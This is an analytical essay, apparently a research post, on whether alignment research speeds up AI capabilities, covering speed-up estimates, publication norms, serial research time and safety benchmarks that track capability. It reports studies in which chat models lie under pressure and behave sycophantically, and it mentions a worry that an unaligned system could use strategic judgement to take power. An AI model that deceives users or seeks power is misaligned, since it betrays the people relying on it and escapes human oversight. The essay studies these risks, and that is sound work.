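| Intent factor | 0.1 | 0.02: 2 days | 0.5: 45 days |
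| Neglect multiplier | 5 | 1: 2 days | 10: 18 days |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.17: 3 days | 0.8: 15 days |
| Replaceability | 0.5 | 0.9: 2 days | 0: 18 days |

The intent factor matters most because it is the least certain. Researchers can at least count the people involved, but nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research adds to capabilities.

Suppose five of the inputs might each be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all the errors went the same way, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 32. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined factor is more likely to be around 2^√5, or 4.7. That gives a range from two days to about six weeks. Several inputs would need to have unusual values together for this route to yield a year.

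### If the whole field changes how it works

Deliberate design could spread well beyond safety researchers. Suppose a share p of capabilities researchers adopt it and each becomes more productive by a fraction u. The intent factor doesn't apply, because these people are trying to improve models. The speed-up is

((1 + p × u)^λ − 1) × (1 − r)

If 10% of researchers become 20% more productive, research input rises by 2%. With λ and r still at 0.5, AGI that would have taken ten years arrives about 18 days sooner. If all researchers become 50% more productive, input rises by half, and 1.5^0.5 is about 1.22. Multiplying that 22% increase by 1 − r gives 11%, so ten years of progress takes about nine. Multiplying λ, p, u and 1 − r would give 12.5%, which is too high because returns diminish noticeably over such a large change.

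| Share who change (p) | 10% more productive | 20% more productive | 50% more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 days | 18 days | 45 days |
| 50% | 45 days | 87 days | 203 days |
| 100% | 87 days | 166 days | 369 days |

If a tenth of capabilities researchers became 10% more productive, the effect would be the same as that of all the direct findings in the first example. So p, u and r mostly determine whether safety research speeds up AI by days or by months.

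Nobody has measured u, but Hugging Face's computing figures for SmolLM3 give some idea of what is possible. Test runs and debugging used 58% as much computing power as the main training run. If better understanding had let the team skip half of that work, it could have built about 23% more models with the same computing power. To build 50% more, it would have had to skip about 90% of the tests and debugging. This calculation ignores that understanding could also lead to better models, but a 50% gain for every team is still very ambitious.

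The effect also depends on whether better understanding saves engineers' time or makes each experiment more informative. If it saves time but engineers run just as many experiments, computing power still limits them. With people contributing a third of research input, a 50% gain in their productivity then brings AGI forward by about four months instead of a year. If each experiment becomes more informative, the chips become more productive too, and AGI comes about a year sooner. Olah hoped for this second kind of gain.

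A value of p as low as 10% may not last. Competition would push every large company to adopt deliberate design if it produced clearly better models, but hardly anyone would adopt it otherwise. A realistic forecast is therefore a large chance of almost no effect and a small chance of a big one.

### How much sooner

Replaceability is harder to judge for a change of method than for a single finding. Christiano suggested a better approach in an argument with Oliver Habryka about the investment ChatGPT attracted. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and preferred to ask how many dollars had moved forward in time, and by how much. The equivalent question for deliberate design is how many years sooner the field adopts it because of safety researchers.

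Take the largest case in the table, in which everyone becomes 50% more productive and progress runs at 1.22 times its old speed. If the field would have made the change anyway, each year by which safety researchers bring it forward saves

1 − 1/1.22 ≈ 0.18 years

or about 67 days. The full year in the table therefore assumes that they bring the change forward by about five and a half years. That was easier to believe in 2019, when few people outside Olah's circle were working on it. By 2026 investors were funding Goodfire to pursue the same goal, and AI agents could do much of the work. One or two years seems more reasonable now, which gives two to four months in this case.

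A more modest gain of 20% for everyone saves about 32 days per year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that safety researchers bring such a change forward by two years. The average saving is then about six days, close to the estimate for their direct findings. But the average is misleading, because the actual saving would probably be zero and could be two months.

1a3orn guesses that interpretability tools might bring capabilities forward by six months over five years. That fits this model if the tools make every engineer about 23% more productive and nobody would have built similar tools otherwise. The productivity gain is possible, but the assumption that nobody else would have built similar tools is much harder to accept.

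### Comparing the model with published guesses

Christiano later estimated his own effect in a footnote to his post. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress in that period by "a few tenths of a percent" and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

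This can be reconciled with the model, which gives the whole safety field a speed-up of 0.25%, because Christiano was working in a much smaller field and part of his work was training language models. With λ and r at 0.5, a speed-up of 0.3% requires one person to supply 1.2% of the research input. An average researcher would do that in a field of about 83 people, and someone three times as productive would do it in a field of 250. Those are believable sizes for the field doing serious work on large language models in 2018, though nobody seems to have counted. The same person would have a far smaller effect among the 20,900 people Zeki found in 2026.

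Habryka's guess of around 10% for the effect of publication norms on capabilities progress comes to about 11 months on a ten-year timeline. In the model, this requires research input to rise by 44% with r at 0.5, or by 21% if nobody else would have produced any of the gain. Safety researchers' direct findings can't plausibly account for an increase this large. With a relative headcount of 4%, equal skill and a neglect multiplier of 5, a 44% increase would require an intent factor of 2.2, meaning their work would have to help capabilities more than twice as much as work intended to do so.

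Ten per cent is easier to believe if the norms cover capabilities researchers too, or if publishing decides whether the whole field adopts deliberate design. Companies act as though publication helps their rivals. Nolan recounts a Financial Times report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. But the more companies keep their best methods secret, the less it matters what safety researchers alone decide to publish.

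### Why individual effects don't add up

Each person's effect is measured against a world in which only that person is missing, so the effects of different people can't be added together. If Christiano brought AGI forward by a few days, multiplying that by the number of safety researchers would not give their combined effect. Nor can we reject the estimate because many such claims would add up to more than all the progress there was.

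Adding up the separate effects of individual contributions can overstate their combined effect. Suppose a safety researcher's finding and an engineer's program together save ten days, but neither is any use alone. Without either one, all ten days would be lost, so each is credited with saving ten days and the total comes to 20.

The total can also be too small. If two teams would each have found the same improvement, removing either one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero even though the improvement is real. Diminishing returns also lower the total. In a field of 100 equal researchers with λ at 0.5, losing one slows progress by about 0.5%, so the 100 individual effects add up to only about half of the progress.

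A researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know her own effect, given what everyone else will do. People deciding on a norm for the whole safety field need to know the combined effect, which can be much larger. If one safety researcher withholds a finding, a colleague working on the same problem may publish it a month later, so her replaceability might be 90%. If all safety researchers withhold such findings, only capabilities researchers are left to make the discovery, and the group's replaceability might be 50%. The group's speed-up would then be five times the sum of the effects its members each measure for themselves.

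## Whether alignment gains more than capabilities do

In the worked example, alignment researchers' findings brought AGI forward by about nine days over ten years. That lost time is worth accepting if the same work moves alignment forward by more than nine days. People who accept premise 5 think it usually won't, because capabilities gain more from the work than alignment does. Whether they are right depends partly on how you compare the two gains.

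### Benefit compared with acceleration

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short online post, argues that people should judge research by how much it raises the chance of success relative to how much it shortens timelines, instead of sorting it into alignment and capabilities, because most practical alignment techniques do both to some extent. The post counts RLHF as both kinds of research and criticises its ratio, since RLHF helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product but much less with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

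How good the ratio has to be depends on how fast each field is moving. Suppose a finding saves x years of one researcher's work on alignment and y years of one researcher's work on capabilities. With a alignment researchers and c capabilities researchers, it brings alignment forward by x/a years and AGI forward by y/c years. Alignment gains more time when

x / y > a / c

If there are four alignment researchers for every 100 capabilities researchers, a/c is 0.04. If the fields had exactly four and 100 researchers, a finding that saved each field one researcher-year would bring alignment forward by three months and AGI forward by less than four days. Capabilities would have to gain more than 25 times as many researcher-years as alignment for the finding to do net harm.

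The commenter who appears to be Mark Xu made a similar case under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, he expected publication to be very good for relative progress unless interpretability turned out to be unusually useful for capabilities.

This is a good reason to doubt premise 5, but it assumes that progress on alignment always reduces risk. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion from a release, and a serious failure would cost the world $100 billion, of which the company would pay $5 billion. With a 50% chance of failure, the company expects to pay $2.5 billion, so it holds the system back. Alignment researchers then cut the chance of failure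 to 10%. The company now expects to pay only $0.5 billion and releases the system, although the expected cost to the world is $10 billion.

Guest and colleagues suggest licensing rules that would let regulators block such a release, and still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall. They advise governments and charities to fund the work that reduces risk most relative to its usefulness, since companies already have good reason to pay for usefulness.

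Researchers may also judge their own ratios too favorably. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts that someone who joins OpenAI to work on alignment will typically look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a project just good enough to defend to acquaintances. It also predicts that people with many ideas will do better than people attached to one big idea, because they can drop the bad ones.

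### The order of discoveries

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner argues that the value of a finding depends on what other people already know and what they will do next, whereas a ratio treats that value as fixed. He imagines a game in which players unlock technologies, and each one makes others easier to reach. Some are superintelligent AI that goes well, and others are superintelligent AI that goes badly. The aim is to unlock a good one first, because the hastiest researchers start building either kind as soon as anyone unlocks it.

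Some of the other players want to discover as much as possible, some want to make money, and some want to build superintelligence of any kind as soon as they can. Steiner calls a technology good if unlocking it for free would improve the chance of winning, given the state of the game and how everyone else plays.

For example, suppose an unsafe system needs only a better training algorithm, while a safe one needs the same algorithm and two years of work on checking a model's goals. Publishing the algorithm today lets hasty developers build the unsafe system two years before anyone could build the safe one. If the researchers who found it wait until the checking method is ready, careful developers can start at the same time as hasty ones. Any ratio calculated from the algorithm alone would be the same in both cases.

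Steiner finds it partly reassuring that people mostly use methods such as RLHF as their inventors intended. He worries more about research on one part of alignment, such as making a model robust to unusual inputs, because someone else can use that part and ignore the rest of the plan. He is less worried about making existing products 5% better than about helping to make an entirely new ability possible.

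He doesn't think that alignment researchers can assume their work is too small a part of the field to matter. He estimated that roughly 300,000 people worked on AI and 300 on alignment, but he counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at a major conference in 2022, most of them about present-day products. He guessed that a researcher interested in robustness for superintelligent AI was effectively in a group of only about ten.

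That would make one person's contribution far larger than the earlier headcounts imply. But the guess leaves out companies' unpublished work and dates from 2023. Several of the largest companies now openly aim to build superintelligence, so many more people must be doing work relevant to it.

The game is more useful for raising questions than for answering them, because nobody has a map of future technologies. Steiner suggests that researchers sketch the part they expect to affect and ask who else would want their results. He concludes that doing nothing would be a mistake, but that researchers should sometimes put off a project because of its side effects.

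### Time that extra researchers can't replace

Nate Soares rejects the claim that research is good on balance whenever it advances alignment more than capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development*, he supposes that aligning AGI will take 1,000 person-years of research:

| Part of the work | Person-years | How people can divide it | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
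| Parallel | 900 | For example, among 180 people | 5 years |
| Serial | 100 | Into four pieces, each of which must proceed in order | 25 years |

If AGI is 26 years away and the serial work takes 25, researchers can finish both the parallel and the serial work with a year to spare. Now suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI then arrives in 24 years, one year before researchers can finish the serial work, even though the project did 90% of the alignment work and shortened the available time by less than 8%.

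The result depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it is ten years away, the serial work would fail either way. The two lost years decide the outcome only if AGI is between 25 and 27 years away. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years would give the serial work a 50% chance of finishing in time, or 46% after losing two years.

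Soares also assumes that other people will do the parallel work anyway. If they wouldn't, the project in his example raises the chance of success from zero to 46%, and the trade is very good. He thinks serial work is the bottleneck, and in his example he is probably right, since the alignment field already has several times the 180 people the example requires. But the true amount of parallel work could be much larger than 900 person-years.

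He expects slow serial work because some advances need new concepts. He doubts that a large team could have produced general relativity quickly, because someone had to spend years rethinking the subject. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation then has to replace. By contrast, he thinks many researchers could study a particular AI system's behaviour in parallel.

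A commenter objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineering has often advanced much faster when governments paid for more engineers, as in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Others doubted that success requires a complete theory. If progress is gradual, practical methods might be enough to align each generation of AI, which could then help align the next.

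Economists have only begun to study how much research can be done in parallel. Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that models of automated research usually ignore the limits on this. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds. AI research has similar limits, since some experiments can't start until others finish.

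This supports Soares's general point, but the same limits apply to capabilities. One commenter asked whether building AGI also has slow serial steps. If it does, work that helps only with the parallel part may hardly change when AGI arrives. Soares's argument is most worrying if alignment still needs a lot of serial work and capabilities need very little.

AI systems doing research could relax the limit by thinking faster. If they did ten years of thinking each year, theory that would otherwise take 25 years would take two and a half. But they would also speed up capabilities, and people would have to trust their conclusions. Trammell adds that copies of one model share the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to work out quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

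Some serial work also can't begin until capable models exist. A commenter noted that small image networks often learn features that are harder to interpret than those large networks learn. Suppose researchers need three years with a certain kind of model before they can align AGI. If a finding brings both that model and AGI forward by six months, they still have the same amount of time between the two. Lost time matters most for theoretical work that people could do today.

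If AGI arrives as soon as many people now expect, a 25-year task won't finish in time whether or not alignment researchers lose the field nine days. The serial-time argument therefore applies mainly to shorter tasks. Suppose AGI is five years away and the serial work is equally likely to take any length of time up to ten years. Losing nine days lowers the chance of finishing in time by about a quarter of a percentage point. Research that raises the chance of success by more than that is still worth doing, even if all of it is parallel.

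### Whether the two gains rise together

The comparison so far assumes that researchers can find work with a better ratio if they look for it. A commenter who seems to be Lucius Bushnaq doubted this in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* He thought that understanding a network helps people align it and improve it in rough proportion, because it is "all one tech tree". Just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and reactors, he expected none for building a powerful AI system and giving it a particular goal. He also thought that giving it the goal was probably harder, so anyone who solved alignment would already have worked out most of how to build AGI.

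Even if he is right that the gains rise together, alignment could gain far more than capabilities. Suppose three findings advance capabilities by one, two and three days, and alignment by 10, 20 and 30 days. The gains are proportional, and every finding is worth publishing. Neel Nanda holds roughly this view. He expects good interpretability to help with both in a fairly correlated way, and to be far better on balance than most capabilities work.

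The comparison with nuclear physics also has limits. Reactors and bombs depend on the same theory, but most reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent and bombs typically need about 90%, so governments can watch for the extra enrichment. AI might also have a shared theory but separate later steps. Bushnaq's claim about order is more troubling. If a shared theory is enough to build AGI before it is enough to align it, it would be dangerous even with a good ratio of alignment gains to capabilities gains.

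Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that measurement can separate gains in alignment from gains in capabilities, whatever anyone expects in theory. Hendrycks later helped test this on a large scale.

### How *Safetywashing* measured the overlap

*Safetywashing* examines whether models that are more capable in general also score better on safety benchmarks. It uses results from 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on the same scale, it uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounts for about 71% of the variation, and the paper uses it as each model's capabilities score.

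They then ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and no models are tied. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. The correlation ranges from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for opposite ones.

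For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
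| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
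| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. Developers could raise their scores on these just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. Arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure were a poor guide to which ones had this problem.

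Even the choice of formula can affect how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, adds a model's calibration error to a term that depends on how often the model is right, p × (1 − p). Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the lower, better score. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

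### Later measurements

Some of the same researchers then built a test to separate honesty from accuracy, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They put a model in a situation that encourages a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client, and also asked it about the same fact several times in a neutral way. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent neutral answers, even if those answers were wrong.

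Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The honesty score has a weakness, because a model can avoid lying by dodging the question without being openly honest. Still, making models larger apparently isn't enough to make them honest.

Other tests support the same conclusion. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 73% on accuracy and one with eight billion scored 64%, but both scored about 56% on honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluated models for use by the Dutch government, found that GPT-5 was the best on facts and the worst on honesty. Across all the models, though, those that did better on facts tended to be slightly more honest.

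However, "safety" may be several different properties, which a single ratio can't capture. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same property often ranked models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a popular test of bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, so a developer could raise that score without making a model less biased.

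The correlations can also change a lot with the choice of models and scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Among the first nine models, how often a model correctly recognised safe behaviour had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. The scoring rule matters too, because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 on R-Judge's main score, higher than five of the 21 real models. *Safetywashing* used only 26 chat models, so its exact figures are also somewhat uncertain.

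A bigger problem is that these correlations show whether more capable models score better on safety, whereas premise 5 is about whether safety research makes models more capable. Newer models are usually trained with more computing power and given more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if neither caused the other. *Safetywashing* also left out transparency because there were no established benchmarks for it, so the paper provides little evidence about the interpretability research that Olah hoped would lead to deliberate design.

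A better test would apply one technique to one model and measure safety and capabilities before and after, as Goodfire did when it reduced hallucinations without changing benchmark scores. But even this would miss what other people do with a finding later. When Anthropic published its work on induction heads, such a test would have found no externality because no model had yet become more capable, but H3's designers used the work months later. Measurement can therefore show that a technique has little direct effect on capabilities, but estimating the effect of a general discovery still requires a forecast.

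### Understanding and recombination

Some people think a gain in capabilities does less harm if it comes from understanding. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough that makes transformers both cheaper to run and easier to interpret. A world with such models might be safer than one that reached the same capabilities through scale and trial and error. If so, bringing more capable systems a day closer through this breakthrough would do less harm than doing so through trial and error, because those systems would be easier to check.

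They immediately give the main objection, that other engineers would probably combine and modify the new designs by trial and error until the results were hard to interpret again. James Payor similarly said in the discussion that people could build an AGI out of parts they understand and still not understand the AGI. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that can affect each other, and training can create interactions that nobody planned.

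H3 is a small example. Its designers understood how the layer recalled a token, but that didn't make it clear how the much larger models built from its descendants reach their answers.

Whether companies keep using designs that people understand probably depends on cost. If the most interpretable design is also the cheapest, they have no reason to abandon it. If they can save 5% by adding something that nobody understands, most will probably do so unless customers or regulators object. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* hoped for a "negative alignment tax", meaning that aligned systems would advance faster than unaligned ones. The commenter warned that alignment researchers could then end up leading the race in capabilities, with the responsibility that brings.

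The claim that progress is safer when people understand it is reasonable for methods that stay in use and help people check the finished model, but it is a weak defence of a finding that helps with design once and is then absorbed into a larger system.

### What people propose to do

The main proposals make different assumptions about how much alignment research helps capabilities and who will use it:

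| Proposal | Assumed effect on capabilities | Assumed uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | Small for almost all findings | Wide readership helps alignment more than capabilities |
| Publish selectively | Small for most findings, very large for a few | Depends on the audience, which authors can partly choose |
| Share within a closed community | Small now, but large if interpretability succeeds | Outsiders would use important findings, while members would keep their promises |
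| Accelerate only abilities that help alignment | Small outside the chosen abilities | Developers can't easily apply the same methods to other abilities |

Nanda wants interpretability to be a large, open field. He thinks researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models without helping them understand models, but that trying to track every indirect effect would paralyse people. He thinks choosing a project matters more than deciding whether to publish it, since research that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. Another contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, identified only as Richard, would publish almost everything and thinks many other concerns are more important.

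That fits the small average effect estimated earlier, but an average is a poor guide if a few findings cause most of the harm. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommend matching the audience to the risk. A researcher can send a private document to trusted colleagues, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, release a paper online, or present it at a large conference. They would take the most care with basic discoveries about how networks work and very little with another example of a known mechanism.

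Suppose publishing a finding openly would advance alignment by ten days and bring AGI forward by five. If you value a day of each equally, the net gain is five days. Sharing it only with a trusted group might give 60% of the alignment benefit with only 5% of the speed-up, for a net gain of 6 − 0.25, or 5.75 days. Sharing privately would then be slightly better, even though publishing also does more good than harm. If publishing brought AGI forward by two days instead of five, publishing would be clearly better.

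The 60% is the hardest number to judge. Hobbhahn and Chan think a fairly small community provides most of the direct benefit to alignment, which favours private sharing. But if interpretability improves mainly because thousands of engineers use and refine its tools, as 1a3orn argued, a small group might get far less than 60%. Private sharing also makes it harder for newcomers to join the field and for critics to find mistakes.

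Soares would accept these costs for important findings. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guesses that interpretability is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that making the research private now would slow the field's growth. But if the field succeeds well enough to matter, he expects it to produce serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe, so researchers would need to start working privately before then. He thinks it is much more important for people working directly on capabilities to keep their results private.

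Bushnaq wants researchers to prepare by agreeing on rules for secrecy and lists of people they trust. Guest and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could help groups working to reduce risks exchange sensitive findings. Steiner is sceptical. He thinks secrets quickly lose their value and researchers should mostly avoid projects they couldn't publish. A closed community would also have trouble deciding whom to admit, because many leading interpretability researchers work for companies that build the most capable models.

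The newest proposals would deliberately speed up some capabilities. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny suggested trying to make AI systems able to automate safety research before they gain more dangerous abilities. Such systems would need to be good at questions with no clear way to check the answer, such as those in philosophy. Wei Dai has suggested improving AI systems' strategic judgement, so that they might recognise when it is too risky to build their successors and help people arrange a pause. He warns that an unaligned system could use the same judgement to take power.

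Suppose AI systems will be able to automate safety research ten months after they become dangerous, and a project brings that ability forward by a year. The ability will then arrive before the danger only if the project brings the danger forward by less than two months. If it brings the danger forward by three months, the ability still arrives a month too late, and everyone has three fewer months before the danger.

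Critics doubt that the effect on capabilities would be so small, because AI systems' weakness at messy conceptual questions also limits their use in capabilities research. They point out that asking a model to think step by step looked like a modest way to get better answers, but worked on many kinds of problem and helped lead to today's reasoning models. They also think trust will be a bigger obstacle than ability, since a system brilliant at alignment research is of little use if people can't tell whether its advice is honest. Working directly on how to tell would help with the same plan, probably with less effect on capabilities.
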